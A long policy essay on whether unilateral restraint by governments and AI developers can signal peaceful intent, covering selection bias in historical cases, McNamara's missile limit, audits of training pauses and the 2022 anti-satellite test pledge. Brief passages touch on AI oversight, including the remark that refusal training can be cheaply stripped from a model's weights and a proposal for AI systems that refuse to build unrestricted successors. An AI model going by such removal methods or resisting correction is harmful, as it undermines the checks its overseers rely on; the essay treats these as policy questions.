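Someone who wants an AI slowdown will look for technologies that people have given up, and may mostly find ones their owners could do without, such as the germ weapons Nixon gave up. The resulting list can be misleading, as an invented example shows.

Suppose governments decide whether to pursue 100 technologies. Eighty are weak, and governments give up 75% of them. The other 20 are valuable, and governments give up 5% of them. A list of restraint cases would then contain 60 weak technologies and one valuable one. AI is more like the valuable technologies, 19 of which governments pursued, so a reader who saw only the list might overestimate how easily governments could give up AI.

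Suppose that historians know about all 39 technologies that went ahead but only 21 of the 61 that governments abandoned, and that the valuable one is among those 21. They would see restraint in 21 of 60 decisions, or 35%, although the true rate is 61%. Maas would be right that people underestimate restraint, and a skeptic would be right that governments rarely give up anything valuable. The skeptic's rate matters more for signals, because a rival learns little when a government gives up something it never wanted.

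But a few forgotten cases could change that rate a lot. If two more governments had secretly given up valuable technologies, the rate would rise from one in 20 to three in 22, or about 14%.

Nuclear weapons suggest that restraint on powerful technologies is not always rare. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) points out that dozens of countries could build or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so. However, a weapon valuable to one country may be worth little to another. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s partly because a small arsenal seemed to offer little deterrence and might have drawn the country into a war. A fair list of cases would have to rate each weapon by its worth to the government that gave it up.

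Restraint can itself make a technology look weak in hindsight, which makes it harder to judge what a country gave up. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how this happened to nuclear power. Plants at first became cheaper as countries built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. A historian who looked only at today's costs might conclude that countries without nuclear power had given up very little.

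### How researchers compiled the lists

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts tried to exclude worthless technologies by looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work. They have investigated three: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds 11 plausible cases that they have not investigated. It also gives three other examples of people who failed to pursue a technology despite an apparent incentive, including AI winters, which were periods of low AI funding.

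| | Maas | AI Impacts | Vermeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for inclusion | Someone delayed, abandoned or never built the technology | Someone gave up substantial value because of harm to others | Influential people already propose its governance as a model for AI |
| Number of cases | About 160 candidates | 3 investigated, 11 plausible | 4 |
| Value | No stated minimum | Estimates in dollars, and in lives for two cases | Not a condition |
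| Motive | Any | Concern about harm to others | Not a condition |

AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but a government that paid for it would share those benefits with the whole world. AI Impacts says it isn't clear whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and Anthropic's valuation suggests that investors agree.

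None of the three investigated cases involves a rival looking for signs of peaceful intent, and weapons take up a single line among the 11 uninvestigated ones. The cases can help explain how scientists, regulators and public opinion stop a technology, but not how a rival interprets restraint. The researcher who studied them cites them in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* as technologies on which existing institutions have achieved a long pause. They show that such a pause is possible, but because the list includes only successes, it can't show how often attempts succeed.

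Vermeer studied nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people already want to apply lessons from them to AI, and also because they differ from one another. He did not limit himself to successful governance. He also discusses failures, and advises caution about copying the way governments handled encryption. But all four technologies went ahead, so his study can't show how often people give up a technology. Choosing cases this way also gives popular analogies more attention, whether or not they fit AI well.

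### American missiles stop at 1,000

A list of abandoned technologies is likely to miss cases of restraint that a rival failed to match. One such case is the limit that US defense secretary Robert McNamara set on American missiles in the mid-1960s. He planned to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris on submarines, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 1,200 Minutemen.

In October 1965, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 224 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By mid-1972 it had 1,618, including some still under construction, according to the official history *JCS and National Policy, 1965-1968*. American forecasts had repeatedly lagged behind the Soviet buildup. In July 1965, intelligence projected 272 to 537 launchers in hardened silos by 1970, and a year later it projected 639 to 900. The 1968 forecast for mid-1972 was at most 1,251.

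Critics of restraint consider this typical. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found no evidence that other countries would hold back if the United States did. They cite Harold Brown, defense secretary under Carter, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, told the three researchers that the limit had made matters worse because it gave the Soviets a fixed number of targets to plan against and "helped to fuel the Soviet buildup".

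But the limit applied to launchers, and McNamara was increasing the number of warheads. The United States was developing missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and by 1964 he had concluded that these made more launchers unnecessary. Under his December 1965 plan, 700 Minutemen would carry one warhead each and 300 would carry three, for a total of 1,600 warheads. Two years later he expected the whole American force, including bombers, to have 8,190 separately targetable weapons by 1976. The Soviet Union did not successfully test a missile of this kind until 1973. The United States could have accepted the same limit on launchers while trying to stay ahead, so Moscow had little reason to take it as a sign of goodwill.

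Former Soviet officials remember seeing no goodwill from the United States. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews from a 1995 study for the Pentagon. The officials had believed the United States was trying to keep its lead, and nearly all had thought it was preparing to strike first. Satellite photographs showed American silos close together and poorly protected, which convinced the Soviet high command that the missiles were for a first strike.

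The interviews also suggest that the Soviet arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested, and objected to cuts because they would cause unemployment. If so, the American limit probably did little to slow or encourage the Soviet buildup, which weakens Perle's argument too. Andrew Marshall, the official who commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much influence. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the Soviet Union was not simply reacting to the United States, so the two publications rely partly on the same interviews.

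According to the official history, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs were each partly right. As McNamara had expected, the Soviets avoided nuclear adventures even after the American lead in launchers disappeared. But they kept building past the level he thought sufficient, and they may always have intended to build a huge force once they had missiles as good as Minuteman.

McNamara's decision to give up missiles is good evidence that a rival may ignore a limit, but poor evidence about signals that require sacrifice, because he thought he didn't need the missiles. Opponents of restraint can therefore make the same mistake as its advocates by citing failures in which the sender sacrificed little. Trachtenberg and colleagues studied eight turning points in American nuclear policy, only two of which were moves toward restraint: forgoing missile defenses around 1970 and relying less on nuclear weapons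 after the Cold War. The matching American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in autumn 1991 are an obvious counterexample to their conclusion, although both governments wanted the weapons gone anyway.

### Reactions that left no record

To study a signal, a historian needs evidence from both the sender and the observer, but governments open their archives unevenly. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, had to compare declassified American intelligence estimates with what Soviet officials remembered after the Cold War. Interviews can reveal why a government made a decision, which documents rarely do, but people forget and recall selectively. Burr and Savranskaya suggest questions for further interviews, including whether Soviet officials had considered how their own forces looked to Washington.

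Historians know more about how Washington judged Soviet restraint than about how Moscow judged American restraint. Plentiful written records cover American reactions to Gorbachev's troop cuts, but the account of Moscow's reaction to Nixon's restraint rests largely on scientists' memories and might look quite different if the Soviet files were opened.

Restraint that no rival noticed leaves no record of a reaction. Suppose governments restrain themselves 40 times, rivals notice 10 of these acts, and they believe 4. A historian who studies the recorded reactions will find that rivals believed 40% of the acts, although they believed only 10% of all the acts. Historians can also underestimate how often rivals believed restraint, if intelligence officers accepted an act as sincere in reports that are still secret.

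The history of AI has similar gaps. Outsiders know about the early version of Claude because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that research on responsible AI usually examines systems already in use, and that outsiders can see little of the earlier decisions about whether to build them.

### Drawing a better sample

A researcher could avoid much of the bias by listing decisions before finding out how they ended. The Joint Chiefs' plans from the 1960s would be a good place to start. Each year the Chiefs sent McNamara a plan with the weapons they wanted, such as a new bomber, a larger missile and a missile defense system, and he approved, delayed or refused them. The researcher would:

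1. Take every request over several years, whatever happened to it.
2. Rate how much the military valued each weapon from arguments written at the time.
3. Find out whether Moscow knew about each refusal.
4. Record what Moscow did next, and keep the cases in which it did nothing.

Valuable weapons are rare, so the researcher should study all of them and only a random selection of the others, then adjust for the uneven sampling when calculating rates.

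This sample would have its own biases. The Chiefs had reason to exaggerate the value of what they wanted. They also stopped asking for some things they were unlikely to get. In 1966, for the first time, they did not challenge the limit of 1,000 Minutemen. Findings from one country in one decade also might not apply elsewhere. To build a similar sample for AI, researchers would need companies' internal proposals, including the ones executives rejected.

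Nobody can say how often restraint works without a sample of this kind. Neither Maas's 160 candidates nor McNamara's limit gives a usable rate. Explanations of why a particular observer changed its mind are more reliable, because they depend on dates and documents from that case. For example, the American estimate written just before Gorbachev's troop cuts is informative even if the case was unusual. The argument that a rival should ignore gestures an impostor could easily make doesn't depend on the sample.

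The correction matters for predictions about AI. Maas lists features that seem to have helped past unilateral restraint: a long and uncertain path to a working technology with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds them weaker or absent for AI. A leading developer is therefore less likely to give up something valuable than a list of 61 abandoned technologies would suggest. If one does, its rivals have reason to be persuaded if such acts are rare because insincere developers refuse, but not if nearly every developer refuses unless it has run out of money or chips.

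## What can an AI developer copy from these cases?

A company can publicize its restraint and keep its promises as easily as a government can. It will have more trouble proving that it held back and that doing so was a real sacrifice, and the most trouble making the decision hard to reverse.

### What six weeks of progress are worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. During a six-week delay (about 1.38 months), it would grow by a factor of 2^(1.38/3.6), or about 1.3. A developer whose models could handle 20-hour tasks would reach 26 hours if it kept working and stay at 20 if it stopped completely.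 If it then resumed at the old pace, its models would handle tasks about 23% shorter on any later date than without the delay.

The estimate of 30% is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would put six weeks of growth between 27% and 34%. It is less clear how much harder 30% longer tasks are. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

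Anthropic probably gave up less than 30%, because it delayed only the pretraining of its next model and could keep improving its existing models. But its progress had also sped up. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, six weeks of lost work in late 2026 would equal about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the equivalent could be from eight to eighteen weeks.

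All these figures assume that the company would otherwise have started on time. Suppose two developers both announce that they have put off a training run from mid-November to January. The first has its chips, data and staff ready in November, so it gives up six weeks. The second is waiting for chips that will not arrive until Christmas, so it gives up about one week. Outsiders see the same announcement and later the same start date from both. To tell the two apart, they would need to know what each company would have done without the delay, which only its internal plans can show.

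Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects focused on alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A company waiting for chips might lend out its idle pretraining staff. But reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and inference, the work of running models for users, would have continued. Moving people off that work therefore looks more like a sacrifice.

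A developer could provide better evidence of restraint by letting an outside auditor read its training schedule from before it decided to hold back. The auditor would state publicly whether the company had been ready to start, without publishing the schedule. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests this use of neutral auditors in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, because disclosing the information that would prove a developer harmless may also compromise its security or trade secrets.

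### What outsiders can check about a training pause

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so it uses a lot of electricity. An electric utility can tell when a data center's power use drops, and a satellite that measures heat can also detect this to some extent. But a developer that stops pretraining will usually use the chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions, and the data center will keep drawing power. High power use is therefore little evidence of whether pretraining has stopped, although low power use is good evidence that it has.

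Chip accounting works more like the uranium balance in South Africa. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period and asks the developer to explain how it used the total. A developer with 100,000 chips has about 100 million chip-hours in six weeks. If its records account for 95% of them, the unexplained 5 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running the whole time. That may be far too few to train a frontier model, but it is enough to train a substantial smaller one. Companies that rent chips have an advantage because the auditor can compare their records with the cloud provider's. The method fails if the developer has chips the auditor doesn't know about.

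Company records can provide some of the detail. Training software saves copies of a model during training and logs what each group of chips is doing, and an auditor can compare these files with budgets and with what employees say. Employees are also a check on the developer, because a frontier training run involves too many people to hide easily. Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI, like the bounties the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud. A single developer could copy this by putting money in escrow for any employee who proves that it broke its pause. As Brundage notes, such a scheme would need careful design to avoid rewarding people for inventing violations or leaking secrets.

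The independent evaluators who worked inside AI companies in autumn 2026 are the nearest counterpart to the inspectors who went to South Africa. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny reports. The same kinds of data could help confirm a pause. But to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. White refused to give the parliamentary committee the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. At OpenAI, six people from the evaluator Apollo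 Research have four months and limited access, though they may explain publicly how the limits affected their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should be able to see. Unlike the inspectors in South Africa, who worked for an international agency, these evaluators depend on terms that each company negotiates.

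Even a thorough audit of a pause would leave three gaps:

- **Algorithm research.** Researchers can look for better training methods in small experiments that hardly show up in the chip accounts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, counts the difficulty of verifying limits on such research among the reasons why a long pause would be hard to sustain. If it continues during the pause, the next run will start late but with better methods, and the developer will recover some of what it gave up. How much is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks progress on algorithms might be much slower if training runs stopped growing, since some new methods may work only at larger scales, but he takes METR's report as evidence against this.
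- **Smaller runs and other kinds of training.** A promise not to pretrain the next model does not cover a smaller model or more reinforcement learning on an existing one. These can be large projects. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.
- **Internal use.** A developer can keep using its best model for research during a pause, just as it can while withholding one from sale, so evaluators would have to see what employees ask the model to do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

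The third gap is a problem for a developer that wants to imitate Gorbachev. His troop cuts were informative because he cut the units an invader would need most. A developer secretly trying to get far ahead would most need to use its newest model to help build the next one. A long, strict limit on that use would therefore be a better signal than a delay in sales or pretraining, but outsiders would also find it the hardest to check.

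### Making restraint harder to undo

After the US Army destroyed its germ weapons, it would have had to make new ones to get them back. A developer that halts a training run, however, keeps its chips, data, code, staff and the last saved copy of the partly trained model, and can resume training from that copy the same day. Deleting the copy would add some delay, but the developer could train the model again from the same data, much as a state with seed cultures can grow new anthrax.

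A contract could make resuming more expensive. The developer might give universities a six-month lease on the chips reserved for its next run and agree to pay $500 million if it took them back early. A developer that expected to gain less than that by resuming would keep its word, but one that saw a decisive advantage within reach would pay. The universities would also have to be willing to enforce the contract, and one that hoped for future favors might agree to cancel it. Competitors would have a stronger motive to enforce a limit, but an agreement with them could break antitrust law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will require government support.

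A company could also write a limit into its charter, such as requiring an outside board's consent for any training run above a certain size. Changing a corporate charter generally takes a vote of the directors and the shareholders, so executives could not lift the limit on their own, and outsiders would probably have some warning. But shareholders who wanted faster growth might vote to remove the limit, unless the outside board could block that too. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is a weaker safeguard. It lets the company weigh a public purpose against profit, so its directors may slow down but do not have to.

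Spending shifted away from training is only partly reversible. Anthropic could easily move the 100 employees back to training, but it can't recover the months they spent on alignment. Money spent on outside evaluation can't be recovered either, though the amounts so far are small. Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluating AI over five years. That expectation isn't binding, and Anthropic's share is less than it reportedly pays SpaceX for one month of computing power.

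Publication is harder to reverse than any of these steps, as with GPT-2. A developer could publish safety methods or measurements of its models, as OpenAI did with its internal progress figures in November. But publishing the wrong thing helps competitors go faster, which would defeat the purpose of the restraint.

Brundage warns that a decisive signal may require a developer to commit to limits it can't accept. A careful company has good reason to resume development if a reckless competitor is about to overtake it. It could include an exception for this in its commitment, but the exception would have to be narrow. Khrushchev's 1958 promise to stop nuclear testing unless others continued meant little, because he already knew that they would.

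### Consistent conduct and kept promises

Outsiders compare a pledge with everything else the company does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing its share sale and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company can want to slow down and still want customers, but it will struggle to convince the public that it is holding back while it tells investors how fast it will grow.

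The share sale could also help, because a company that misleads investors in its prospectus may have to compensate them. Anthropic could use the prospectus to state how much revenue it expects to lose to safety delays and under what conditions it would accept further delays. A vague warning that safety work might affect growth would add little, since such warnings are common and an insincere company would include one too.

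Follow-through is the easiest feature to copy, provided the company doesn't promise too much. On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet the pledge. Soviet officials did similar damage in 1989 by adding promises to Gorbachev's speech that the army then broke. If Altman had promised only limited access, the same agreements would have met his pledge.

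Anthropic's pledge was easier to keep because METR's staff had already been working there for a month when Amodei made it. That makes the pledge less of a sacrifice, but a developer with little credibility may benefit from starting with promises it is sure to keep.

### Does restraint hand the lead to less careful rivals?

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose stopping alone, because the companies that continue may be worse. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with numbers. Suppose very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if the most careful company builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If that company has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% while it stays in the race and 60% if it drops out. Amodei applies the argument to countries. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable,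 partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The argument is much stronger against dropping out than against a short delay. Carlsmith distinguishes dropping out from "burning a lead", in which a developer uses its head start to spend more time on safety without falling behind. A company eight weeks ahead can wait six weeks and still be first. Such delays have to be short, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that keeps its place also gives up less, so its competitors learn less about its intentions.

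Carlsmith also questions whether rivals will race regardless of what the company does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country should rush if its rival does. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country should hold back too, provided it values a world shaped by both countries at least 56% as much as one it leads alone (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Game theorists call a game with these preferences a stag hunt, and the sincere players in Kydd's model share them.

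Each side must then judge how likely the other is to hold back. Suppose the country is sure to win if it rushes, and values a shared world at 80% of a world it leads and a world its rival leads at 50%. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same. A side that visibly holds back can raise the other's estimate, while a country that announces that its rival will never cooperate may make this true. Carlsmith adds that the reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless.

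Amodei hopes competitors will copy good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this claim, but OpenAI did promise embedded evaluators on the day he called for them, and then delivered a weaker version. Amodei also says that this influence works better for the leading company, so fewer competitors may follow a developer that gives up its lead to set an example.

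The objection also depends on the company's belief that it is more careful than its competitors. If three developers each race because each believes it is the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three go faster than any of them thinks is safe. A company that uses this argument to justify continuing should therefore let outsiders compare its safety record with its competitors', since its own confidence is no evidence that it would be safer in the lead.

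## What can a government copy from these cases?

Unlike an AI developer, a government can bind every company on its territory by law, admit foreign inspectors, and promise how its armed forces will behave. But its promises are harder to believe, because a government with overwhelming power could gain far more than a company by breaking them.

### Promising not to use an overwhelming advantage

Patell and Guest start from an extreme case in which the United States gets AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else, and with it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But a rival that feared for its survival might still start a preventive war before the United States became too strong.

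Restraint here means that the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it easily could. This differs from a slowdown because the country could keep building AI and limit only how it used the technology.

They find that sunk and installment costs can't support a promise not to attack, because an aggressive government would bear them too and wait to attack. A penalty that falls only on an attacker is more promising. If the penalty is larger than the gain from domination, even an aggressive government will keep its word, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces.

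But AI may raise the gain from betrayal above any penalty available today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In the earlier example, a sincere sender gained 2 from mutual trust and an insincere one gained 1.5 from deceit. If AI raised the gain from deceit to 1.9, only a sacrifice between 1.9 and 2 would distinguish the two types. Once that gain passed 2, no sacrifice that both types must make would distinguish them.

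The penalties may also become less of a deterrent. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and other countries' disapproval matters less to a government that no longer needs them.

### When leaders change

A government that is sincere now may not stay sincere (the type shift problem), so a penalty large enough to deter today's leaders may not deter their successors.

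Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm, and an attack by an all-powerful United States would do it 100. A rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage will refrain from war only if it thinks the chance of American leaders turning aggressive is 20% or less (20 ÷ 100).

Their main reply to both problems is that no real government would be so certain. If the rival thinks the United States has only a 25% chance of gaining the advantage, then by the same calculation the rival can tolerate a chance of aggression as high as 80%. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

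Uncertainty could also frighten a rival into assuming the worst about secret programs, and some gestures might make this more likely. For example, Patell and Guest suggest that Congress get fuller reports on secret weapons designed with AI, but they warn that a rival could take the reform as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

### Making an attack impossible

A more ambitious approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States would act now to make it very hard or impossible for itself to destroy its rivals later. It might build AI systems without the abilities needed for such an attack, or systems that refused to help with one no matter who asked. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not have to trust any American leader, present or future.

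A rival would find it very hard to be sure of a government's restraint on AI. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply remove its training to refuse. The rival would also have to establish that no undisclosed system existed, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. The inspectors in South Africa had a similar task, but they had to account for the output of only one plant.

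Even an AI system that never worked on weapons could make discoveries that others use to build them. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor. They point out that the requirement could make AI systems harder to correct, and that someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

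They also describe measures that fall short of a full guarantee:

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | The United States uses its chips remotely, and the host country can seize or destroy them after an attack | An all-powerful United States might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only after an enemy attacks, or shut down over its territory | Either side might fool the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
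| Automatic degradation | Detection of an American first strike cuts the power to military data centers | A false alarm could disable them when no one had attacked |
| Stronger war powers | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | The law might not cover a very short attack |

Only the last row is close to ordinary politics, and lawmakers would have to write the rules carefully. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be.

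### The pledge not to shoot down satellites

A recent American promise shows how governments respond to restraint that is real but requires little sacrifice from the country making it. On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from the Earth's surface against satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which tracks developments in space security, had counted 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968.

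Allies followed within months. Canada joined in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) reported that Switzerland, Australia and France had joined by early December. About three dozen countries have now joined. But only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed satellites in such tests, so none of the countries that joined in 2022 had to end a practice of its own.

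That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, but none of the three other countries that had tested anti-satellite weapons supported it. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

Russia and China had explained their objections in October, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022), which five other governments also signed. They called the pledge "a step in the right direction, although insufficient", because it still allowed a country to build these weapons, keep existing ones, test them without hitting anything and use them in war. They also complained that it favored countries that already had the weapons.

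That complaint was fair. The United States had destroyed a failed spy satellite with a modified missile defense interceptor in 2008, so it already knew that its equipment worked. It can also keep building and testing interceptors for missile defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defense interceptors and anti-satellite weapons need the same rocket motors and guidance systems. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometers can usually lift it to a height of about 1,000 kilometers. Satellites also follow predictable paths and, unlike incoming warheads, are rarely surrounded by decoys.

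A country that has never tested a weapon would have to rely on it without having seen it work. Eisenhower made much the same objection to the Soviet nuclear test halt of 1958. But Russia and China had also tested anti-satellite missiles successfully. They would have given up less than most countries by joining, so their own argument doesn't explain why they refused.

*Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offers a better explanation. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would block American plans to put missile interceptors there. The United States prefers rules about behavior, beginning with a ban on the kind of test that Russia and China have run. Each side offers to restrict itself only where it would lose little that it values.

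Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, supported the pledge but acknowledged that it largely put into words American practice since 2008. They also noted that the United States depends heavily on satellites and so has an unusually strong interest in preventing debris. An American government planning to attack other countries' satellites could easily have made the same promise.

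The 2022 US pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests has two features worth copying. Outsiders can check it, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that they can track. It has also outlasted the administration that made it, though any president could drop it and Congress has never written it into law. A law would make it harder to reverse. Congress imposed a similar limit in 1985, when it barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow also refrained. The following year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

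Other American conduct has since weakened its message. On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had weapons in orbit, the first such acknowledgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). China warned of an arms race. Russia's foreign ministry said the announcement threatened long-term stability in space (The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026). In December an American military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space (CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*). The United States had kept the terms of its promise, but the competition had moved to weapons the promise did not cover.

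### Who speaks for the country?

The United States government built the interceptors it promised not to test against satellites. But private companies build the most capable AI, so a rival has to decide whether the companies' conduct reveals anything about the government's.

Chinese military researchers seem to have taken a company's program as a sign of American national power in 2016, when AlphaGo, built by Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, drew this conclusion from a close reading of some Chinese military publications. He also examined more than 11,000 of them using the synthetic control method, which combines comparable cases to estimate what would have happened without an event, and found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's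 publications on AI.

His evidence is about capability, and a rival may well treat promises differently. A Chinese analyst who counts Anthropic's models as part of American strength need not count Anthropic's slowdown as American policy, and would have good reason not to. Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei called for one, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could decide who used Anthropic's models. On the other hand, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, which a company that simply obeyed the government would not have done.

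American observers view Chinese companies similarly. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of China's AI industry, argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between state, military and private sector, and treats AI systems as instruments of its power. A Chinese developer that announced a pause would therefore face the same doubts in Washington.

A company's slowdown can reassure a rival state if it leaves the country with weaker AI. It can also reassure the rival about the government's intentions, but only if the government makes the company's limit official policy, for instance by applying it to every developer and to its own laboratories.

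### What governments have held back from

The clearest commitments so far concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the same principle. Few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine, so China may have accepted the principle for its own reasons. The promise is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intent, though it may still prevent an accident.

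Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders thought "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, and that it should not act on its own in major military operations (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The word "major" also leaves open whether superintelligence could act on its own in smaller operations.

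The gap between such statements and military practice may be wide. Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. But Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, found two dozen Chinese tenders and patents for using AI in drones that could recognize targets, track them and fly in formation with little human intervention. Such drones would be consistent with the promise if a person still approved each attack, but a foreign observer can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for that approval.

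Brundage suggests that militaries might eventually test one another's AI systems, as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. He thinks this would need stronger foundations than exist today, and proposes starting with trials on commercial systems. He also warns that a military may prefer to look dangerous to deter an attack.

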